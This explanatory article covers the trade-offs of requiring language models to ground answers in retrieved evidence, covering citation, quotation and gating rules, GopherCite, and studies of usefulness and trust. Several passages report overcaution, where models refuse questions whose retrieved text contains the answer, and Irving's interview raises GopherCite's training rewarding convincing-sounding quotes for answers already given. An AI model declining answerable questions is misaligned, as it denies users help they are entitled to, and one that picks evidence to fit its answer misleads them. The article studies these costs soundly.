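# What it costs in coverage and helpfulness to require AI models to ground every answer in evidence

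## What an evidence requirement is and how its cost is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by producing text from patterns they learned in training. The text tends to be fluent whether or not it is true, and a reader who doubts it has little to check it against. One response is an evidence requirement, a rule that an answer, or each claim in it, must have a supporting source that the system can show. The source usually comes from retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model. An answer is grounded if those documents support its claims, though it can still be false because the documents can be false.

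Research on such rules grew quickly once chatbots became common. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text that models tie to evidence, 96 of them from 2024. Three quarters worked with citations and 13% with quotations.

A system that may answer only from evidence must decline questions for which it has none, including some it would have got right from memory. How much coverage and helpfulness this loses depends on the form of the rule, what is measured, and what the system is compared with.

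### Four forms of the rule

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the town swimming pool is open on Easter Monday and what a swim costs. The search finds only the pool's price list, which gives £6 for adults and doesn't list holiday hours. A model that isn't required to ground its answers in evidence might reply that the pool opens from ten to four and that a swim costs £6. The price comes from the page, but the hours are a guess from memory, which may well be right.

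The lightest evidence requirement is an instruction to cite. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave models a handful of 100-word passages, two worked examples and an instruction to put a passage number after each statement. Such an instruction doesn't ensure that the citations support the statements, so the pool answer may come back unchanged except for a reference after each sentence, and the reference for the hours may lead to a page that does not mention them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the cited answers of four commercial search engines in early 2023, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences.

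A stricter form requires verbatim quotes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, DeepMind's GopherCite. Under this requirement, the user sees "£6" with the line from the price list. There is no line to copy for the hours, so the model must either leave them out or attach an irrelevant quotation. An exact quotation guarantees that the words appear in the source, but not that they support the claim.

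A model can also learn the rule through training. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) assembled 19,000 questions, each with documents and two responses. The preferred response was a cited answer, or a refusal where the documents were insufficient. The other had a fault, such as an unsupported answer or an unnecessary refusal. They then trained the model to give responses like the preferred ones. Ideally, a model trained this way gives the price, cites the page, and adds that the page lists no holiday hours.

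Training a model to abstain when evidence is missing can have a very different effect from only instructing it to. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 863 questions, each asked once with the supporting passages and once without. With only an instruction to abstain when support was missing, the model still answered 33% of the unsupported versions and got 30% of the supported ones right. After training on both versions, it answered none of the unsupported ones and got 66% of the supported ones right. The scoring accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, which probably favors the trained model because it had learned the expected wording.

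The last form is a gate, which withholds an answer unless a verifier (a model, a program or a person) accepts it. The gate in *SURE-RAG* (2026) splits the answer into claims, scores every claim against every passage, combines the scores, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and releases the answer only if the result reaches a set threshold. In the pool example, a gate on whole answers replaces the entire response with "I could not find enough to answer", so the user loses the price as well as the hours. A gate on single claims deletes only the sentence about the hours and keeps the price.

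### Three costs and their measures

A system required to ground every answer in evidence may answer fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and abstention is declining to answer. Among the four search engines that Liu and colleagues examined, NeevaAI abstained on 22.7% of 1,450 queries and the others on fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI showed its answers within an ordinary page of search results, so users lost little when it abstained.

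Coverage should be reported alongside accuracy when answering, which is the share of correct answers among the questions attempted. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that neither number is sufficient by itself, and a test by Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, shows why. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 700 questions about the video game Minecraft, all answerable from their document collection. The model attempted 96.0% of them with its reasoning mode on and 78.7% with it off. Accuracy when answering was nearly the same, at 72.6% and 72.2%, but accuracy over all 700 questions was 69.7% with reasoning on and 56.8% with it off. Almost all of that gap came from abstention, which accuracy when answering does not measure. The model did abstain more often where it should have with reasoning off. On 300 further questions that the documents could not answer, it abstained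 87.7% of the time, against 73.7% with reasoning on.

A system may also say less in each answer. For a gate that filters single claims, the natural measure is claim retention, the share of a draft's claims that survive filtering. The pool answer keeps one of its two claims. If a reference answer exists, one can measure how much of its content the response contains.

Two better-known measures, citation recall and citation precision, describe how well a system obeys the rule. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. For example, suppose a response has three sentences and three citations, all attached to the first sentence, and two of the citations support it. If they support it fully, recall is one third and precision is two thirds. A system that cited every page on the web after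 each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

A response can score very well on both measures and still teach the user little. Gao and colleagues tried a shortcut that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but it covered few of the expected points. Evaluations therefore need to measure content as well as citations.

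The third cost is that agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, may leave tasks unfinished. An agent told to book a swim for Easter Monday may stop because it cannot confirm that the pool is open. The usual measure is the share of tasks completed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and passes if the repaired program passes its tests. An agent that stops and reports missing evidence gets the same zero as one that submits a faulty repair. Benchmarks scored this way count every task the evidence requirement leaves unfinished, but not the errors it prevents.

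### Compared with what?

Comparing a grounded system with a model that answers from memory often hides any loss from the evidence requirement, because the documents help so much. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It got 28.6% right from memory and 94.8% right with a document search. With the search, it was also told to stay within the documents, but the overall gain hides any loss from that instruction.

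To isolate the effect of an evidence requirement, researchers have to give the same model the same documents with and without it. Thakur and colleagues did this with six open-weight models in nine configurations, using 299 answerable questions, each with one retrieved passage. The models declined 5–19% of the questions when they could also use their own knowledge, and 33–78% when they were told to use only the passage.

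Some of this apparently heavy loss may have been unavoidable, because the search had supplied the right passage for only 46% of the questions. Measuring the avoidable part requires a third comparison, with a perfect judge of the evidence. Li and colleagues define this ideal formally. For a question with correct answer g and supplied documents C, let s(C, g) equal 1 if C contains sufficient correct support for g, and 0 otherwise. The ideal system outputs g when s = 1 and abstains when s = 0, regardless of what the model remembers. In the Minecraft test, such a judge would have declined at most 54% of the questions. A configuration that declined 78% was therefore refusing some questions that its passage did answer, while one that declined 33% was probably answering some from memory.

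The perfect judge's coverage can be low. Song and colleagues count a question as answerable if the supplied documents support at least one of the expected claims. By that test, 610 of 948 questions were answerable in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, but only 295 of 1,000 were in QAMPARI, where the answers are lists. A model that answers only 30% of QAMPARI questions may therefore be following the rule correctly.

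### When withholding answers pays

Whether a loss of coverage is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a system with no evidence requirement answers all 100 questions, and a check that requires evidence then withholds 30 of those answers.

| | Free system | Gated system | Withheld by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 63 | 12 |
| Wrong | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | |
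| Accuracy when answering | 75% | 90% | |

If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer minus k, the free system scores 75 − 25k and the gated system scores 63 − 7k. The gated system scores higher when k exceeds 12/18, or about 0.67. With no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), the free system leads by 75 to 63. With a penalty equal to the credit for a right answer (k = 1), the gated system leads by 56 to 50.

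The same threshold follows from the single answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). Of the 30 withheld answers 40% were right, and k/(k + 1) equals 0.4 when k is 0.67. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns this into a proposal for benchmarks: state a confidence level t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering pays only above confidence t. (For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points; the preprint prints 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.)

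The arithmetic assumes that an abstention loses the user nothing and that the gate leaves the remaining answers unchanged. If each abstention loses the user 0.2 points, say in time spent looking elsewhere, the 30 abstentions subtract 6 points and the break-even value of k rises from 0.67 to 1. The second assumption can fail when a model is trained, because training can change the answers themselves. In mathematics, a model trained to write solutions that are easy to check is less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

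Stricter thresholds generally give up more right answers for each error avoided. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports a system that got 52.6% of questions right on a test with deliberately misleading evidence. Withholding the least certain fifth of its answers raised accuracy on the rest to 62.0%, and withholding half raised it to 78.0%. Per 1,000 questions, withholding a fifth gives up about 30 right answers to avoid 170 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, exceeds 0.18. Going from a fifth to half gives up another 106 right answers to avoid another 194 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if k exceeds 0.55.

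Abstention gives up more right answers for each error it avoids when the unrestricted system is already accurate, because there are few errors to catch. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for the vendor CustomGPT.ai, compared its product with two rivals. Google's product answered nearly everything and got 96.8% of all questions right, while CustomGPT.ai's abstained on 11.1% and got 86.6% right. By the published rates, the more cautious product gave up about ten right answers per 100 questions and avoided fewer than one wrong one. That is worthwhile only if an error does roughly 14 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The products run on different models, so the comparison illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't isolate the effect of abstention.

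### Where the losses come from

An evidence requirement blocks some correct answers because the evidence does not exist or the search did not find it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the expected answers in ASQA. A model may still know the rest. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the documents did not suffice. Even a system that judged evidence perfectly would withhold those answers, because the rule requires it to refuse when the documents it has are insufficient. Better retrieval can reduce this loss.

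The verifier may also reject an answer that the documents support. The automatic checker that Gao and colleagues used agreed with human judges 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Small error rates add up in long answers. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, and one rejection blocks the whole answer, an answer with ten supported claims passes only 60% of the time.

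A model may also be too cautious and decline to answer even when the retrieved text contains the answer. Thakur and colleagues asked which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, but Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues traced a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures in pilot runs to this kind of abstention.

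Only these last two losses, the verifier's errors and the model's excess caution, are needless, because a perfect judge with the same documents would have answered. Avoiding them lowers the break-even value of k. Suppose the documents supported 7 of the 12 right answers withheld in the example. A system that released those 7 and still withheld all 18 wrong answers would lose only 5 right ones, so it would have a net benefit once k exceeded 5/18, or about 0.28.

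## GopherCite: a quotation for every answer, and the choice to decline

DeepMind's GopherCite, which appeared in March 2022, was an early attempt to make a large language model support every answer with evidence. It replies with a short claim and a verbatim quotation from a web page, or with "I don't know". It is a version of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). In an example from the announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), plain Gopher was asked how often Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics and listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that names 1932 and 1980, so a reader can quickly check the answer.

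### From question to quotation

The system sends the question, unchanged, to Google Search and collects up to ten pages. It then cycles through the pages and writes many candidate responses, as many as 64 in the tests, each based on a single page. Each candidate consists of an answer, a page title and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the software blocks any continuation that does not occur in the source, which keeps the quotation verbatim. A second model, the reward model, scores all the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If that score is below a set threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead.

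The reward model is a smaller Gopher, with 7 billion parameters, that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Menick and colleagues trained it on 33,242 pairs of answers. People rated 27,425 of these, and the researchers built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a collection of fact-checked claims. The raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They saw the quotation and the page title but not the rest of the page. The reward model doesn't see the rest of the page either, so it cannot detect when the next paragraph contradicts the quotation.

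The researchers built two versions of the model that writes the candidates. They trained the supervised version to imitate about 5,000 answers that raters had found both plausible and supported. They then trained the reinforcement-learning version further to raise its reward-model score.

Both versions write the answer first and then pick the quotation, so the quotation need not be the reason for the answer. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) suggested to Irving, a GopherCite co-author, that the training seems to reward a model for finding convincing-sounding evidence for whatever it has already said. Irving replied that one quotation was never supposed to be enough. He planned to let models offer several quotations and let opponents answer with others.

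### Ratings when the system had to answer everything

The main tests used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual queries people typed into Google, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Several raters judged each answer, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of answers that were both supported and plausible. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 6 to 8 points either way.

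| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised version, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Supervised version, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement-learning version, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement-learning version, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answer and paragraph, chosen by people | 83.5% | |

The best results, 80.0% (±6.1) and 66.9% (±7.0), probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because the researchers kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer linked to a source. Such questions are more likely to have an answer that a web page can support.

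Most of GopherCite's quality came from choosing among many candidate answers. Picking the best of 64 instead of taking the first raised the supervised version's score on Natural Questions by 30 points. This takes more computation but loses no coverage, so it is a better way to avoid bad answers than declining, at least until the gains level off. Reinforcement learning improved the first answer but reduced the gain from extra candidates, perhaps because it made them more alike.

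Choosing by score also made the reinforcement-learning version's answers on ELI5 less plausible as the number of candidates grew. The paper includes one answer that was supported but useless. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with those words.

Menick and colleagues also compared supervised versions with 1.4, 7 and 280 billion parameters on Natural Questions, each time using the 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose from up to 64 candidates. Larger models received clearly better ratings, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Since the reward model stayed the same, the comparison is evidence that larger models write answers that are easier to support. It doesn't test whether they are better at judging when to decline, which researchers examined in later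 work on training for refusal.

Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones, with a tie counting as half a win. They preferred GopherCite to the reference answer 49.5% of the time (±7.8) on Natural Questions, and to the top Reddit answer 42.9% of the time (±7.4) on ELI5. GopherCite's claims were shorter on average than the Reddit answers, even though the researchers had excluded unusually long ones. The instructions behind the training data favored answers that "make you read less", whereas those for the Reddit comparison favored detail, up to a point. This mismatch may explain part of the gap on ELI5.

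None of these tests measures how much the quotation requirement alone reduces coverage or helpfulness, because the researchers never had the trained model answer from the same pages without a quotation.

### What the threshold gave up

Declining to give the lowest-scoring answers raised the share of the remaining answers that were supported and plausible. With the threshold set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of questions, that share was slightly more than 90% on Natural Questions and slightly more than 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was a better basis for choosing which answers to decline than the probability that the writing model assigned to its own answer.

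The break-even calculation from the previous section shows what was given up for this improvement. Here, a good answer is one that raters found both supported and plausible, and the figures are rounded to 90% and 80%.

| Per 100 questions | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, all questions attempted | 80 | 67 |
| Good answers, 70 questions attempted | 63 | 56 |
| Good answers withheld | 17 | 11 |
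| Bad answers withheld | 13 | 19 |
| Break-even k | 1.3 | 0.6 |

On Natural Questions, declining to answer is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On ELI5, the threshold is about 0.6 times.

The reward model caught a smaller share of the bad answers on ELI5 (19 of 33, or 58%) than on Natural Questions (13 of 20, or 65%). Declining was still a better trade-off on ELI5 because there were more bad answers to catch. On Natural Questions, even a perfect judge that had to withhold 30 answers would have withheld 10 good ones, since only 20 were bad.

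These values of k are rough because the samples are small. If 92% of the remaining answers on Natural Questions were good instead of 90%, k would fall from 1.3 to 1.1. Each set of questions also has its own curve, so the score needed to reach the 70% point may differ between them. A developer who set one threshold for all questions could see quite different coverage on the two sets.

Newer systems show the same kind of curve. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, cut coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and the error rate among answered questions from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, the stricter setting loses about 2.5 right answers and avoids about 7 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile once k exceeds roughly 0.35. This shows that a more cautious system can lose fairly few right answers, but not that the method is better than GopherCite's,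 because the questions are different.

For GopherCite, the table probably understates how much correct information the threshold withheld, because an answer counted as bad may be true but have a weak quotation. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford". The town is on the Aire, but the quotation mentioned only the rugby team, and the raters marked the answer as unsupported.

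### Exact quotations that cover half the claim

The Castleford fault remains, even though models no longer have much difficulty quoting exactly. After supervised training, Gopher copied its sources perfectly only about 75% of the time unless the software forced it to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 recent models 222 clinical questions along with sections of medical guidelines, and told them to put a verbatim quotation after each claim. Eleven of the models did so for more than 90% of their claims, without special training or enforcement.

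Far fewer of the quotations supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% had full support. In one case it recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, and the quotation supported taking aspirin but not the starting date. GPT-5 mini did best, at 78.3%, slightly above the larger GPT-5.4 at 75.6%. A larger model therefore doesn't guarantee better support, although three lightweight models were the worst at attaching quotations at all. Longer sentences were harder to support, but the Claude models trailed GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

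Most of the missing evidence was in text that the models had already read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A strict filter that deleted every claim not fully supported by its original quotation would have removed about 63% of Opus 5's claims, roughly three quarters of them needlessly. Explicitly telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but did not fully solve the problem.

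### Claims that no short quotation can support

Some true claims cannot be supported by a short quotation, however well the model quotes. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The evidence for it is easy to find, but a quotation would have to list the occupation of every president. A perfect judge who could read the whole collection of documents would accept the answer, so the loss comes from the quotation format.

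Negative claims also require complete evidence. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. Twenty search results without the phrase don't justify answering "no", and neither does a full list of main-track papers if the conference had other tracks. A full list for the whole conference does, if none of the titles contain the phrase. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence does not mention the thing in question, "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E). Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

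The researchers tested three smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and the same listed facts, and differed only in whether the list was complete for the question. Without guidance, the models answered "no" in 37–76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". When the researchers told Qwen the rule for choosing between the two answers, it gave an unjustified "no" in 26.9% of such cases and needlessly answered "unknown" in 13.2% of the others. When they also told it to choose "unknown" if in doubt, unjustified "no" answers fell to 13.0%, but needless "unknown" answers rose to 30.6%.

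The same difficulty arises in checking research. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a claim by an automated research system that earlier methods had not tested a particular design. The abstracts of four related papers were not enough to verify or refute the claim, since an abstract need not mention every experiment. Both the automatic and the human assessment rated it unverifiable.

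Statistics and comparisons are a problem for a similar reason. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives a more everyday example, "Who is the youngest candidate?", which requires checking every CV. A quotation of one candidate's age can't show that nobody else is younger.

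Allowing more quotations helps only if the search finds all the relevant passages. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, tested counting questions such as how many datasets researchers use for a certain task. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, every existing search method they tried found less than 10% of the passages needed. Their method filters the whole collection step by step and can restore passages it has discarded. It found 21%, and 49% with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. More thorough searching can therefore find more of the evidence, but a system that required complete evidence would still have to decline many of these questions.

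Other claims need an argument as well as evidence, or rest on common sense that nobody bothers to write down. GopherCite can't provide an argument or a second quotation. The GopherCite paper suggests debate as a partial remedy, in which an opposing model looks for a counterexample to a negative claim, and the claim stands if the model finds none. According to the paper, statistical claims would probably need something stronger than debate.

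### Supported answers that are false

A quotation can also support an answer that is untrue. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though not as true. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them", based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

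Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common misconceptions and other falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on it supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Plain Gopher, prompted without sources, scored 21.2% on the second measure, so the quotations barely improved it.

On truthfulness alone, GopherCite scored 22.4%, below plain Gopher's 31.0%. On this benchmark, a noncommittal reply such as "no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. About 10% of plain Gopher's answers fell into that category, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's, which accounts for the whole difference. In this test, GopherCite nearly always gave a substantive answer, even when declining would have been better.

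The requirement to quote makes some of these errors more likely. Few people write pages explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there is little to quote for the true answer, while the slogan is easy to find. GopherCite can do well when someone has published a correction. It correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it found an article debunking the 10% myth. A stricter threshold wouldn't reliably remove the false answers, since the reward model learned from raters' judgments of whether answers were supported, and raters accepted "wings" as supported.

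Such errors are probably rarer on ordinary questions. Irving told Filan that he thought few of the answers raters had accepted on Natural Questions and ELI5 were false, but that he did not believe the team had calculated a good estimate.

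## How people rate answers that stay close to their sources

GopherCite's raters liked its quoted answers about as much as the reference answers to factual questions, but less than the top Reddit answers to questions that needed an explanation. Two Stanford University studies, published in 2023 and 2024, suggest that copying text word for word reduces usefulness more than requiring evidence does, although at first they appear to show that people find answers that stay close to their sources less useful.

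### Four search engines in early 2023

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023, giving each the same 1,450 queries. Of these, 700 were real Google searches and 300 came from the Reddit forum ELI5. The rest were keyword searches based on how-to articles, debate questions written by a language model, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford.

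The 34 raters first read each response without its citations and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that it was helpful and informative. They then saw the citations and judged whether these supported each sentence. The last column of the table gives BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording that is higher when sentences copy more of the text they cite.

| | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall | Shared wording |
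|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5% | 51.5% | 31.3 |

The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness is −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But it rests on only four pairs of averages, and the usefulness scores differ by at most 0.28 points. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation this strong, positive or negative, roughly 4% of the time by chance, and the audit measured several things that might have correlated. Citation recall has a weaker correlation with usefulness, about −0.53, which is negative only because of YouChat. Among the other three products, those with higher recall had higher usefulness scores.

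Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the inverse relationship. A page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied sentences from those results, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question. A product that departs from its sources can more easily write something relevant, but the pages it cites may not support what it writes.

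The figures for shared wording only partly fit this explanation. Bing Chat copied the most and had the highest citation precision, but perplexity.ai copied the least and had the second highest. YouChat copied more than perplexity.ai, yet its citations were less precise and raters found it more useful.

The pattern also reverses when we compare kinds of question instead of products. For Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia, usefulness averaged 4.62, precision 77.4% and recall 63.4%. All three were lower for the All Souls essay questions, at 4.38, 67.8% and 44.3%. The products could be both useful and well supported when the web contained a direct answer, which suggests that usefulness suffers mainly when the evidence doesn't fit the question.

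### From quotation to free writing

A cleaner comparison would keep the model and the evidence the same and change only how closely the answer follows its sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) came close to this with 480 questions. GPT-4 built an answer out of quotations from relevant web pages, then rewrote that answer in three progressively freer ways. The study also tested a plain list of excerpts, a system in which GPT-4 answered from memory and Google software looked for citations afterwards, and Google's Gemini app as it was in August and September 2024.

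The table's third column shows citation recall, which Worledge and colleagues call citation coverage. The first five figures in that column follow from the rules or from the paper's counts of unsupported sentences.

| Form of answer | What the form allows | Fully supported sentences | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | Passages from the pages, unchanged | All, by design | 236 |
| Quoted | Exact quotations with a few linking words | 90% | 57 |
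| Paraphrased | New wording, with nothing added or left out | 89% | 60 |
| Condensed | Omissions and conclusions, but no new claims | 85% | 33 |
| Free | New claims without a source | 76% | 38 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | Anything | 43% | 34 |
| Gemini | Unknown | 15% | 48 |

One question was "Explain to a third-grader: what is the hierarchy of the episcopal church". The quoted answer was accurate but used phrases such as "synodical governance" and "bicameral General Convention". The paraphrased answer replaced the second phrase with "a big meeting called the General Convention" and explained that bishops and deputies attend it. The condensed answer compared the church to a big team whose leaders and members meet every three years to decide important things.

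The condensed answer suits an eight-year-old best, but it claims that the members work together to make sure everyone agrees. The quotation cited for this mentions only "shared authority", so the claim breaks the rule against adding anything. A reader who saw only the answer would probably not notice.

A free-form answer can supply information that a quoted answer leaves out. Asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, a model gave a quoted answer that described "her" role and the Emmy she won for it but didn't name her. The free-form answer added that she was Elaine Stritch. Her name was in the retrieved pages, so a better choice of quotation would also have supplied it.

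Thirty-one raters scored the answers. From the list of excerpts to the other end of the range, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, though a list of excerpts is barely an answer. Over the same range, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, and by more for Gemini. Raters also took up to three times as long to check a sentence.

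The step from quoted to condensed answers matters more for an evidence requirement. It lowered the share of supported sentences by about 5 percentage points and clearly raised perceived usefulness. About a quarter of the quoted answers in the researchers' samples (144 of 554) got less than the top mark for usefulness. The condensed versions of those answers got the top mark 90% of the time. Some of this improvement may be chance, since a second rater might also have given the original answers better marks.

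Many of the weaker quoted answers were too long. On questions that required combining facts, about half of them listed the facts without drawing the conclusion. For example, one question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave their nationalities as Argentine and British but didn't state that the countries were different.

Gemini's citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences, but raters found it about as useful as the condensed answers, so the weaker support brought no visible gain in usefulness. When GPT-4 worked from quotations chosen in advance, its citation precision was 95–100% across forms of answer ranging from quoted to freely worded. Much of the tradeoff in the 2023 products may therefore have come from how they found their citations.

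Condensed answers take more work to check. Even when a quotation was only paraphrased, raters needed over 40% more time per sentence, because they had to compare meanings instead of only making sure the quotation was not out of context. Condensed sentences also combined more sources, with 1.9 citations per cited sentence compared with 1.2 for quoted ones. But condensed answers are much shorter, so the time to check a whole answer rose less.

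Requiring sources also reduced coverage. When GPT-4 had to answer a sample of 300 questions from retrieved pages, it declined 44. Most of these refusals came from retrieval, as the search had found nothing suitable in 32 cases. The other 12 were needless, because the pages addressed the question. GPT-4 with citations added afterwards failed to respond to only 4 of the 300, and Gemini to 13. When the researchers supplied pages known to contain the answer, GPT-4 declined none of another 300 questions.

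### What a usefulness score leaves out

Raters usually cannot tell whether an answer is true, so a confident false sentence can raise its usefulness score. For example, an answer that invents a swimming pool's holiday hours looks more complete than one that admits to finding none. In both studies, raters also scored usefulness without seeing the citations, so good citations could not raise the score. These scores therefore probably overstate how much an evidence requirement reduces real usefulness. Automatic tests of the same model with and without citations can score correctness directly.

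The scale that Worledge and colleagues used also favored short answers. The top mark was for a response that "is concise and seems to be a satisfying answer", and irrelevant details were one of the grounds for the lowest mark. Long quotations were bound to score badly. Their length is a drawback for a reader in a hurry, but a lawyer checking a contract might prefer the longer version.

The four products in the 2023 audit also differed in much more than how they cited. They ran on different models and searched in different ways, and NeevaAI declined more than a fifth of the queries. Any of these differences could explain a gap of a quarter of a point in usefulness. The 2024 study avoids most of these differences, and its results show that strict quotation makes answers less useful. Usefulness rose substantially while every sentence still had to follow from its sources, so the results don't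 show that this rule has the same effect.

### Citations and trust

Outside such studies, people see the citations, which affect how much they trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each in March 2024 and rate their trust in every reply from 1 to 10. Each participant saw replies with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search based on the reply, while others got random links from other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

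The researchers say in the paper's summary that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones only about 0.13, and they do not report a test of whether the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also treated ten ratings by the same person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

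Of the participants who were shown links, 42% hovered over one at least once to see its address, but they did so in only 9.8% of the replies. When they hovered over random links, trust averaged 7.55, no higher than without citations.

A much larger experiment gives stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on nine topics such as gun control and vaccines. On average, adding reference links raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The increase was statistically clear for only three of the nine topics.

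Citations can still help people who have a reason to check them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Sources made them more likely to follow the assistant when it was right and less likely to when it was wrong. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT. They reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked its sources. They still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

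Participants in that experiment had to find a correct answer, while those in Li and Aral's only had to say how much they trusted one. This may explain why sources improved judgment in that experiment but raised trust indiscriminately in Li and Aral's. It also means that the benefit of citations depends on how often people check them, which a usefulness score given without citations cannot measure.

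### Votes on newer products

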